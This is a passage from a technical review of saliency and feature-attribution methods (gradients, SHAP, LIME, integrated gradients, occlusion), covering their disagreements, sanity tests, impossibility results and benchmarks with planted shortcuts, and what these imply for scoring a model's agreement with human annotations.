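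Their first dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, agreed closely with each other. So did gradient × input and integrated gradients, which measure contribution. But neither method in the first pair agreed with either in the second. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, but with k = 5 that means little, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so the measure can't fall below 0.6.

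The methods disagreed more on text. The model sorted news sentences into four topics, and Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 highest-scoring words in each method's map. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both maps. The gradient-based methods agreed with one another more than with LIME or KernelSHAP, so the grouping found on tabular data doesn't always hold.

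On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. These figures don't fairly compare the two families, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored hand-outlined regions, usually only a few per photograph, while the gradient-based methods had to rank tens of thousands of pixels. Krishna and colleagues did not compare the two families with each other on photographs.

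They also surveyed 25 researchers and practitioners. This group was mostly unlike the first, with 13 people from universities. Each participant saw five pairs of maps for the defendant model and said which map they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which map better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition selects the more plausible map, which could hide the unexpected behaviour that an analyst needs to find.

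Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or uncertainty, but this is 12 of just 14 people.

### When disagreement is informative

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey argued that much of this disagreement is unsurprising. The plain gradient and KernelSHAP, for example, compute different quantities. They say a conflict between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a notion of absence, a path and a distribution of altered inputs, and that it otherwise reflects the analyst's choices.

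They propose checking a disagreement in four steps:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output, such as the score for one class, and use the same features. Pixels and superpixels are not comparable.
2. Compare the baselines and what each method means by an absent feature.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the earlier checks leave nothing else to explain it.

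These checks would remove many false alarms. For example, if one analyst explains a probability and another explains the score from which the network calculates it, their maps can differ even when everything else is the same. The checks also show what researchers should report when they publish an alignment score, besides the name of the saliency method.

Disagreement between methods can still reveal something about the model. For a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give the same scores. If they differ, the model must be non-linear somewhere between the baseline and the input. In the three-feature example, occlusion gave neither ear any credit and Shapley values gave each ear half, which was a useful sign that the model could use either ear in place of the other. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this reading, since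 disagreement on tabular data was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

The reply also doesn't solve the problem with alignment metrics. Anyone who reads the IoU of 0 or 1 in that example as the model's agreement with people needs to know what that score measures.

### Agreement with words that people marked

Comparisons with human annotations have not settled which family of saliency methods to prefer. Researchers have made these comparisons most often with text, where annotators can mark individual words, and their results conflict. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) describes two earlier studies. Attanasio and colleagues (2022), who studied misogyny detection, found that model-agnostic methods were closer to people's choices than gradient-based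 ones. Atanasova and colleagues (2020), who studied text classification more broadly, found the reverse.

Kamp and colleagues ran their own comparison using a language model that had to decide whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs averaged 21 tokens (words or parts of words), of which annotators had marked about four as important. When every method had to select the same number of tokens, LIME, a version of SHAP and the plain gradient matched the annotators' choices better than integrated gradients and gradient × input did. Kamp and colleagues describe the order of the top three inconsistently, so we can't tell from their study whether the plain gradient beats the model-agnostic methods, LIME and SHAP.

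How closely each method matched people depended heavily on the number of tokens selected. LIME and SHAP did relatively well with a small selection, while the gradient-based methods needed a larger one to match people as closely. Kamp and colleagues then set the number separately for each map by counting its peaks, meaning tokens that scored above both their neighbours and the map's average. SHAP maps had 4.5 peaks on average and integrated gradients maps had 7.3. With this rule, the advantage of LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient disappeared.

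The studies therefore differ in task, data, model and how they score a match. Atanasova and colleagues scored the ranking of words against the human marks, which doesn't require a fixed number of words. Kamp and colleagues conclude that researchers should not generalise results across models, datasets and tasks. Their own experiment used one model and one dataset, so it can't settle the disagreement between the two earlier studies.

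Even a consistent result would show only which maps are more plausible. The annotators marked words that justify the right answer, and the model may have reached that answer in another way. Prasad and colleagues point out that models for this kind of task sometimes do surprisingly well when given only the second sentence. A faithful map of such a model would give the first sentence almost no importance and so match the annotations poorly, while a method that tended to highlight nouns and verbs regardless of the model would match them better.

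*Saliency Cards* advises using human annotations to judge saliency methods only where the model is known to rely on the annotated features. Without that knowledge, choosing the method that best matches human annotations and then using it to measure a model's alignment with people inflates the measured alignment.

The choice of saliency method also affects comparisons between models. Prasad and colleagues used integrated gradients and found that smaller versions of three language models matched people more closely than the larger versions. On 60 examples marked by experts, the average correlation was 0.34 for the smaller versions and 0.23 for the larger ones, after subtracting the correlation expected from unrelated explanations. They wrote that any faithful method could replace integrated gradients. But in Kamp and colleagues' experiment, integrated gradients was among the methods whose match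 with people changed most, so the size result may not hold with LIME or the plain gradient.

### Settings within one method

Agreeing on a single method would not end the disagreement, because changing that method's settings can reverse its map. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied this with a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water usually looks dark. They altered one patch at a time, as in occlusion, and measured how the predicted probability of water changed across the rest of the area the network had marked as water. The patch's score was the average drop in that probability. A negative score meant the original patch had lowered the probability.

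The first experiments varied the size and shape of the patches. Squares 128 pixels wide, each covering a sixteenth of the image, produced larger scores than squares 8 pixels wide because they changed more of the input. But a large square over a narrow river also covers the land on both banks, so you can't tell from its score whether the river or the land mattered. Patches that followed the outlines in the image reduced this overlap. Changing only the patch size could therefore produce a different salient set for the same river.

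The replacement made an even bigger difference. Schlegel and Hänsch tried five:

- the lowest value in the image channel
- the average value of the background
- a random value based on the patch's surroundings
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in random order

Replacing patches with the lowest value made background seem to support the prediction more than water did. That value is so dark that the network tended to treat a blanked field as water, so the replacement added a new signal as it removed the old one. With the background average, the result depended on the scene. In one group of images with wide rivers, water supported the prediction and background counted against it. Shuffling the pixels reversed both signs in that group, and generally highlighted the shoreline. An analyst who kept only the supporting patches from that group would have been left with water after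 using the background average, but land after shuffling.

Schlegel and Hänsch then removed patches in order of importance and measured how well the network still found the water, using an overlap score where 1 is perfect. With maps based on the lowest value, the score stayed near 0.8 at first and in many scenes collapsed only after most of the image was removed, so those maps had ranked the important evidence near the bottom. Maps based on the background average did much better in two of the five groups of scenes. In one of these, removing the 10% of the image ranked most important lowered the score to about 0.3. In the other three groups, these maps also ranked background first and performed poorly.

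This test has a bias that we would expect from Han and colleagues' experiment. To remove water, Schlegel and Hänsch replaced it with the background average, which one of the competing methods also used to make its maps. They first tried random noise, but the network classified the noisy areas as water regardless of what had been there. The poor result for the lowest value is still convincing because it has a clear physical explanation, but the evidence that the background average is better is weaker.

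### Comparing the two families

In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust and colleagues identify ten attributes for choosing a saliency method, drawn from 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations. They also divide faithfulness into three kinds of sensitivity. A saliency map should change when an alteration to the input changes the output, when the analyst asks about a different class, and when the model changes. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

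The table uses five of the ten attributes. For sensitivity to the model, it gives the results that Sarpong and Commey collected from random-weights tests like those Adebayo and colleagues ran. A method passes if its maps change substantially when the model's weights are randomized.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of one map | Random? | Settings to choose | Random-weights test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
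| Plain gradient | Derivatives | One backward pass | No | None | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives | One pass per noisy copy | Yes | Noise level, number of copies | Passed |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives | One pass per step | Only with a random baseline | Baseline, number of steps | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Derivatives at a convolutional layer | One backward pass | No | Layer | Mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Derivatives and internal rules | One backward pass | No | None | Failed |
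| Occlusion | Outputs | One run per patch position | Only with a random replacement | Patch, step, replacement | No result listed |
| LIME | Outputs | One run per altered input | Yes | Pieces, replacement, weights, samples | No result listed |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | One run per sampled combination | Yes | Pieces, replacement, samples | No result listed |

Gradient-based methods usually take less compute and often require fewer decisions. However, some can alter the derivatives during the backward pass and lose their connection to what the network computes, as Guided Backpropagation does. Model-agnostic methods have some protection against this because they calculate every score from the model's outputs. The lack of listed test results for them still matters, because a coarse map could, for other reasons, change very little when the weights do. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement,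 since a map can change completely when the weights do and still be wrong about both networks.

Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people about these attributes, eight of whom had used saliency methods and had chosen them partly for their popularity. The interviewees' needs conflicted. One researcher who altered the backgrounds of images needed a method that responded correctly to changes in the input, while another, who worked only with unaltered data, didn't care about that. One interviewee even defended randomness, hoping that repeated runs would reveal several reasons for the same prediction.

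### Matching the method to the question

Neither family is the better proxy in general, because each contains methods that measure sensitivity and methods that measure contribution. To find out whether a slight change would alter the output, an analyst can use the plain gradient, or SmoothGrad if the result is too erratic. A claim that a model "relied on" a helmet or a source tag is usually about what would happen without it. Integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and occlusion come closer to measuring that, provided the analyst can defend the baseline or replacement.

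Occlusion, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP still differ when cues can substitute for one another. Occlusion is suited to testing whether removing one particular patch would change the output, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP are suited to dividing credit among all the features present.

Model access and computing time also limit the choice. A computational biologist interviewed for *Saliency Cards* used proprietary models through a website, which ruled out gradient-based methods. Another researcher computed statistics over whole datasets and needed speed above almost everything else. For an alignment metric on tens of thousands of images, integrated gradients is often the practical way to measure contribution, with occlusion or KernelSHAP on a smaller sample as a check.

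Model-agnostic methods have an advantage when a developer compares a convolutional network with a transformer. The developer can cover the same patches with the same replacement and measure the change in output the same way for both networks, without choosing comparable layers or accounting for how derivatives behave in each design. The networks may still react differently to the artificial patches, so the developer should repeat the comparison with at least one other replacement before concluding from different scores that the networks rely on different things.

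## What follows when the saliency map misreports the model

An alignment score depends on both the model and the saliency method, so an error in the map can change the score while the model stays the same. The table shows what can happen, depending on whether the model relies on the features a person marked or on others, and whether the map shows this correctly.

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
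|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the annotated features | High score | Low score: a false alarm |
| Model relies on other features | Low score | High score if the map wrongly marks the annotated features: false reassurance. Otherwise low |

A high score can come from a sound model or from an unsound model whose map hides the problem. A low score is just as ambiguous. A misleadingly high score is usually more dangerous, because it gives developers a reason to stop investigating, whereas a low score prompts them to look further.

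Whether a high or a low alignment score deserves more trust depends on the direction of the saliency method's errors. Suppose a model relies on the object in 60 of 100 pictures and on the background in the other 40. One method highlights the object in a quarter of each group, regardless of what the model used, and is accurate on the rest. It gives 70 high scores, 10 of which wrongly indicate that the model relied on the object, and 30 low scores, all correct. A second method errs equally often but highlights the background instead. It gives 45 high scores, all correct, and 55 low scores, 15 of which wrongly indicate that the model relied on the background.

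### A boat recognised by the water

A network might recognise boats by the water around them, while the saliency method always highlights the main object in a picture, whatever the network does. If the annotation outlines the boat, the IoU between the map and the annotation will be close to 1, and Shared Interest will label the correct prediction "human aligned". The developer might discover the problem only when the network fails to recognise a boat on a trailer, or reports one on an empty lake.

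A network that recognised boats by their hulls would get the same IoU, so the score contains no information about the network. A faithful map would have marked the water and scored close to 0.

No common method is quite this bad, but Adebayo and colleagues describe a close parallel. They compared saliency maps for an ImageNet network with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture and uses no model. Some of the maps were strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The edges also often coincided with features that seemed relevant to the network's prediction. A person who expects the network to use the object can easily take its outline as confirmation.

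### Random and systematic error

Bang and colleagues write that their average over a dataset "accounts for one-off saliency mistakes". To see how far this goes, we can split the alignment score for picture i into three parts:

Aᵢ = Tᵢ + b + eᵢ

Tᵢ is the score a faithful map would get, b is an error the method makes on every picture, and eᵢ is a random error that averages zero. If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, they typically shift the average by about 0.02 for 100 pictures and 0.001 for 50,000. Adding pictures doesn't reduce b. In the boat example, T is about 0 and b is about 1, so a larger collection of boats would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

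Averaging over 50,000 pictures did not remove the difference between saliency methods in Bang and colleagues' results. The highest average IoU was about 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients and 0.6 with Grad-CAM, a gap hundreds of times larger than one-off mistakes would explain. The cause must be something that recurs across pictures, such as the resolution of the maps or the way the researchers cut them. The gap alone doesn't show which average is closer to the truth.

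Even random mistakes in a saliency map don't always cancel out in the score. Suppose a network relies on exactly the 20 pixels that a person marked, but the saliency method randomly misses five of them and adds five from the background. The salient set and the annotation share 15 pixels and together cover 25, so the IoU is 0.60. Averaging over more pictures with the same number of mistakes still gives 0.60, even if the mistakes fall on different pixels each time. A correct map would score 1, the highest possible IoU, so mistakes can only lower the score.

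Saliency methods can share a systematic error, so agreement between them doesn't rule one out. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied how the language model GPT-2 Small represents the sentiment of film reviews. They scored 116 of its internal features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, and the rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They then altered each feature and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The scores correlated with the size of these changes at only 0.20 to 0.28, and hardly at all with their direction. Part of this gap may arise because they computed the scores for a small classifier trained on the features but measured the effects in the language model itself.

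Xie and Al-Moubayed also found a problem with averaging the importance scores themselves, rather than alignment scores. Among the features active in a sentence, that sentence's own SHAP scores gave weak information about the direction of each feature's effect, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 for the two classifiers they tried. Scores averaged over many sentences tended to give the wrong direction, with correlations of −0.31 and −0.44.

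### The randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to detect saliency methods whose maps do not depend on the model. In one, the model randomisation test, they randomised the network's weights in stages, from the output back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for one ImageNet network. They also tried randomising each layer on its own.

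The data randomisation test shuffles the training labels but keeps the architecture and training procedure the same, so the network can reach high training accuracy only by memorising each picture's label. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on shuffled labels and compared their saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, failed.

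The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In the maps for one picture of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after they randomised several blocks of the network, and the pixels' ranking by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

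In a linear model, gradient × input can rank the same feature first even after the weights are randomized. With the input (10, 1, 0) and the weights (0.5, 2, 3), it gives the scores (5, 2, 0). Replacing the weights with the random numbers (−0.8, 0.7, −0.1) changes the scores to (−8, 0.7, 0). Feature 1 still has the largest absolute score because its input value is so large, though the sign of its score has changed. The plain gradient returns the weights themselves, so its ranking by absolute value reverses.

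This matters for alignment metrics because analysts often take absolute values before thresholding a map. If the salient set contains every feature whose absolute score is above the average, it is {1} for both sets of weights, so its IoU with any annotation is also the same. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map and produces similar results whatever the model's weights are. They caution that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

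### Criticisms of the test

The test assumes that a faithful map must change when the weights do. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that whether this holds depends on the task. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to respond to. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so their maps could be similar and both be correct.

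Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which part of the input should not affect a trained network's output but would affect a random network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this test. The evidence consists of example maps rather than a measured similarity, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the model.

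The original failure still matters for ImageNet users, because most ImageNet pictures show one central object. If a method gives similar maps for a trained and a random network on such pictures, an alignment score based on those maps can't distinguish the two networks, even if the maps are correct.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. When they blurred regions of pictures and compared the effects with the saliency scores, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but it did worse than all three in the randomisation test.

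They found that the randomisation test rewards noise. Researchers often compare the maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps of random noise have an expected covariance of zero, so this factor is close to its minimum for maps that aren't negatively related. Pure noise therefore gets an excellent result although it says nothing about any network. The plain gradient's scattered maps may owe some of their success to the same effect.

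Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after a model's top layers are randomised. The lower layers remain intact, and if they don't respond to the surface of a lake, no network built on top of them can use it, so the lake should score low both before and after the change. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer can leave even the outputs largely unchanged. Binder and colleagues accept that good maps should depend on a model's weights, but conclude that the randomisation test can't rank saliency methods.

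Later researchers have tried to repair the randomisation test or used it more cautiously. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise and another that avoids biased similarity measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a complementary test in which the model's behaviour stays the same by design, so any change in the map counts against the method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation only as an additional diagnostic. In its experiments, the SplitLRP method still produced almost identical maps (rank correlation of about 1.00) after the last three layers had lost their learned weights.

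*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. In its experiments, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM were among the methods most sensitive to the weights of convolutional networks, but the paper warns that sensitivity does not imply faithfulness.

The choice of similarity measure can decide whether a saliency method passes a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests the built-in saliency maps of a medical imaging network. After full randomisation, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, where 1 means identical up to scale. But the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. The overlap is more relevant for an alignment metric that keeps the top 10% of a map.

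*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns randomisation into a formal hypothesis test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found what looked like meaningful brain activity. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a trained network and a randomised copy, and trusting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained one. The paper calls this a low bar. This comparison can expose some false findings, but incompatible explanations may still fit a network equally well.

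Other tests of saliency methods also confuse faults in the method with the behavior of the model. Robustness tests, for example, add a little noise to an input and treat a large change in the map as a fault in the method. But the noise may also change the model's output, and a map that changes with it may be accurate. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that barely visible noise could make a network misclassify about half the altered copies of a picture, and slightly more noise raised this to 85%. They propose comparing maps only between inputs that look similar and produce similar outputs.

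Sarpong and Commey still recommend reporting at least one randomisation test, but alongside separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

### An impossibility theorem

A saliency map can change when the model changes and still not be enough to answer an analyst's question about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can happen with every saliency method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

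A method is **complete** if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, as they do for integrated gradients. The baseline can also be a collection of inputs, and then the definition uses their average output:

Σⱼ Φⱼ(f, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Φⱼ is the score of feature j, and X is a random draw from the baseline. Some models are sums of single-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p). A method is **linear** if, for every such model, it gives feature j the same score as it would if the model were fⱼ alone.

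The theorem concerns what happens to the output when feature j changes by up to δ and the other features stay fixed. The analyst tests a null hypothesis, for instance that the output stays constant, against an alternative, for instance that it rises in a particular way. The analyst sees only the saliency scores and decides, possibly with some randomization, whether to reject the null hypothesis.

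- **Specificity** is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, for the model where that probability is lowest.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, again for the least favourable model.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values beyond the range x ± δ, and the baseline must have some chance of falling there. A black baseline usually meets this condition, because it is far from most pictures. Second, the possible models must include every function that behaves in the chosen way within the range and consists of two joined linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

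Under these assumptions, every way of deciding from the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, the scores are no more useful than guessing. Someone who rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time without looking at the model has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which already reaches the limit.

An example with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 shows the idea of the proof. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(1) − f(0), however f behaves between 0 and 1.

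| Model | Score | Behaviour near the input |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | Constant |
| Rises steadily, f(x) = x | 1 | Rising |
| Always 1 | 0 | Constant |

The flattening model and the steadily rising one have the same score but behave differently near the input. If an analyst who sees a score of 1 rejects "constant" with probability p, specificity is at most 1 − p because the flattening model is constant there, and sensitivity is at most p because the rising one isn't, so the two can't add up to more than 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since a model may ignore all but one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

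An alignment metric based on SHAP or integrated gradients has the same limit, because the cut and the overlap use only the scores. It would give the flattening model and the rising model the same IoU. However, the score of 1 correctly measures how much either model's output would fall if the feature went to its baseline. The theorem is therefore most damaging when an analyst reads the score as sensitivity to small changes. When several features interact, a score can also misstate the effect of removal. In the example of the dog's ears, each ear scored 0.5 although removing either one changed nothing.

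The bound also describes the worst case, and saliency scores might be more reliable for trained networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that the scores can fail on ordinary models too. They considered the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, for a fixed n of at least 2, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline is suitably chosen. A complete and linear score gave the wrong sign for the slope in between a quarter and half of the functions.

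### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested saliency scores on trained networks, using five tables of data (on wines, credit applications, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of abalones) and three collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 test examples. For each feature they examined, they made 20 copies of the example with that feature moved by up to 10% of its range, to see how the network actually behaved. They tested how well the saliency scores predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

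SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally did better than a baseline of zeros, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a user could not know this beforehand. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though they also failed in many cases.

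On the images, every method performed close to chance. This is weaker evidence against alignment metrics than it may seem, because the experiment tested ten randomly chosen pixels one at a time. A single pixel rarely matters much, and alignment metrics evaluate regions. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change, the gradient can identify with a specificity and sensitivity of 1 whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Methods that are both complete and linear remain subject to the bound however small the change is. The gradient's guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes, such as removing the water from a picture of a boat.

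Linear models are also an exception, because they behave the same way near an input as everywhere else. They don't meet the assumption about the range of possible models, and most saliency methods describe them correctly.

An analyst can also skip the saliency scores and query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, and the analyst wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen values of the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues obtain

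specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five queries find it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the chance of finding the effect exceeds 90% only after about 20,000 queries, so the method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for searching a whole picture.

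The theorem concerns different models that get the same scores from one method. It does not prove that saliency methods must disagree, though it is sometimes taken to. In the table of one-feature models, completeness forces SHAP and integrated gradients to agree exactly if they use the same baseline, and the analyst still can't tell from either method's scores which model produced them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also overstates the result when it reports that no attribution method satisfies intuitive requirements across broad classes of model. The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, so it doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, the plain gradient or LIME, which researchers have often used for alignment scores.

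### When a local explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person can rule out after seeing an explanation. The person starts with a set of models that could be in use and learns the output for one input, which rules out every model that would give a different output. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

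By this definition, the gradient is uninformative to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable. For example, the functions x + 0.001 sin(5000x) and x − 0.001 sin(5000x) never differ by more than 0.002, but at x = 0 their gradients are 6 and −4. A tiny ripple can produce any gradient, so the gradient at one point puts no firm limit on the model's behaviour elsewhere.

This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' result about the gradient, which concerned changes small enough to stay within one ripple. The gradient becomes informative if the person also knows limits on how steep the function can be and how quickly its slope can change. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth has a known limit.

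Günther and colleagues also prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. Someone with 50,000 maps of an arbitrarily complex model still can't rule out with certainty any pattern of behaviour on new inputs that the outputs don't already rule out. This is a more basic obstacle to averaging maps than systematic error, because it applies even if the method computes every map exactly as intended.

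The proofs cover tabular data and address what maps can establish with certainty. Many maps might still make one account of a network much more probable than another, but Günther and colleagues leave that possibility to future research. To get a guarantee from the maps, a developer would also need evidence about the network itself, such as a limit on how abruptly its output can change.

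## Tests on models whose reasons were planted in advance

Researchers can test whether a saliency method reveals a network's reasons by adding a misleading cue to the training data, such as a hospital's tag on every X-ray from one class. Once they have checked that the trained network uses the cue, they know what the method should reveal. A faithful map should highlight the tag, and an alignment metric that compares the map with an outline of the bone should give a low score.

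Accuracy alone seldom exposes a shortcut. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reason* that test data often come from the same source as the training data, so the cue works just as well in the test. Planted shortcuts also complement the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns the least favourable model, by showing how saliency methods perform on actual trained networks.

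### What a fair test needs

Adding a cue to the data doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) checked an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on these pictures was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both, although the benchmark's designers had assumed that it would rely only on the background. The benchmark would therefore have counted a map that highlighted the animal as wrong, even though the map could have been correct.

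Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making everything except the cue useless. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. A network that ignores the cue can't expect to exceed an accuracy of

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the accuracy limit without the cue is 50%, so a network that reaches 95% on a reasonably large test set must be using the cue.

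A more direct check is to add the cue to an image and see whether the output changes. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) do this with images that the network assigns to other classes and count how many switch to the cue's class. They treat a network as relying on the shortcut (a "shortcut model" in the rest of this section) if more than 85% switch. They treat it as normal (a "sound model") if fewer than 10% switch for every cue and class, and it can then serve as a control.

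A test needs a sound model, one that ignores the planted shortcut, to catch false alarms. Suppose a saliency method highlights any bright tag, whether or not the network uses it. The method would pass on the shortcut model, and a researcher would find the fault only by testing it on the same tagged image with a network that ignores tags.

The researcher also has to mark the right region as the correct answer. If one class has a watermark at the top of the picture and the other at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty space at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a cue could have appeared. They criticise earlier benchmarks for counting only where it did appear, which can penalise a correct map.

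### A coloured square on handwritten digits

Bang and colleagues made two versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by adding a coloured square, five pixels wide, to the top left corner of every picture. The colour identified the digit in one version (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on) and was random in the other. They trained a small network on each version.

When the colours matched the digits, the shortcut model was 99.6% accurate and the sound model 98.1%. With random colours, the shortcut model's accuracy fell to 46.1%, while the sound model's stayed at 98.1%. Bang and colleagues then made saliency maps with Vanilla Gradients and compared them with both the digit and the square.

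| | Sound model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Top pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Top pixel on the square | 0% | 93.7% |
| Average IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Average IoU with the square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

The comparison with the digit would have alerted a developer who had never thought about the square, and this kind of warning is the main attraction of an alignment metric. Once the developer suspected the square, they could use the same formulas to confirm the suspicion.

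However, the shortcut model's reasons were not entirely known. With ten digits and random colours, a network that used only the colour would be right about 10% of the time. The shortcut model was right 46.1% of the time, so it must also have used the digit, and we can't say exactly how often a faithful map's top pixel would have been on the digit. The sound model's top pixel missed the digit in about 30% of pictures. These misses aren't necessarily errors, because Vanilla Gradients measures sensitivity, and whitening a few black pixels beside a 3 can make it look like an 8.

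### A hair-colour bias in smile detection

For a more natural shortcut, Bang and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which smiles are more common with black hair than with blond. They strengthened this pattern to 100 to 1 in the training pictures and 10 to 1 in the test pictures. They trained the sound model on pictures in which smiles were equally common with both hair colours.

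On the biased test pictures, the shortcut model was 93.6% accurate and the sound model 91.8%, so a developer comparing only these scores would have chosen the shortcut model. On balanced pictures, the shortcut model's accuracy fell to 66.2%, while the sound model's was 92.4%. The shortcut model was almost always right about the common combinations of hair and expression, but only 15% and 47% accurate on the two rare ones.

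With Grad-CAM, the top pixel fell on the mouth in 26.3% of pictures for the sound model and 0% for the shortcut model. The average IoUs were 0.175 and 0.005.

A score of 26.3% seems low for a sound model. Bang and colleagues explain that its maps often included the cheeks and eyes, which also change when a person smiles, so people might use them to recognise a smile too. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may also have contributed, since the centre of a large blob can easily land beside a mouth. A developer with only this model would have seen the top pixel miss the mouth in almost three-quarters of pictures and might well have suspected a bias that wasn't there.

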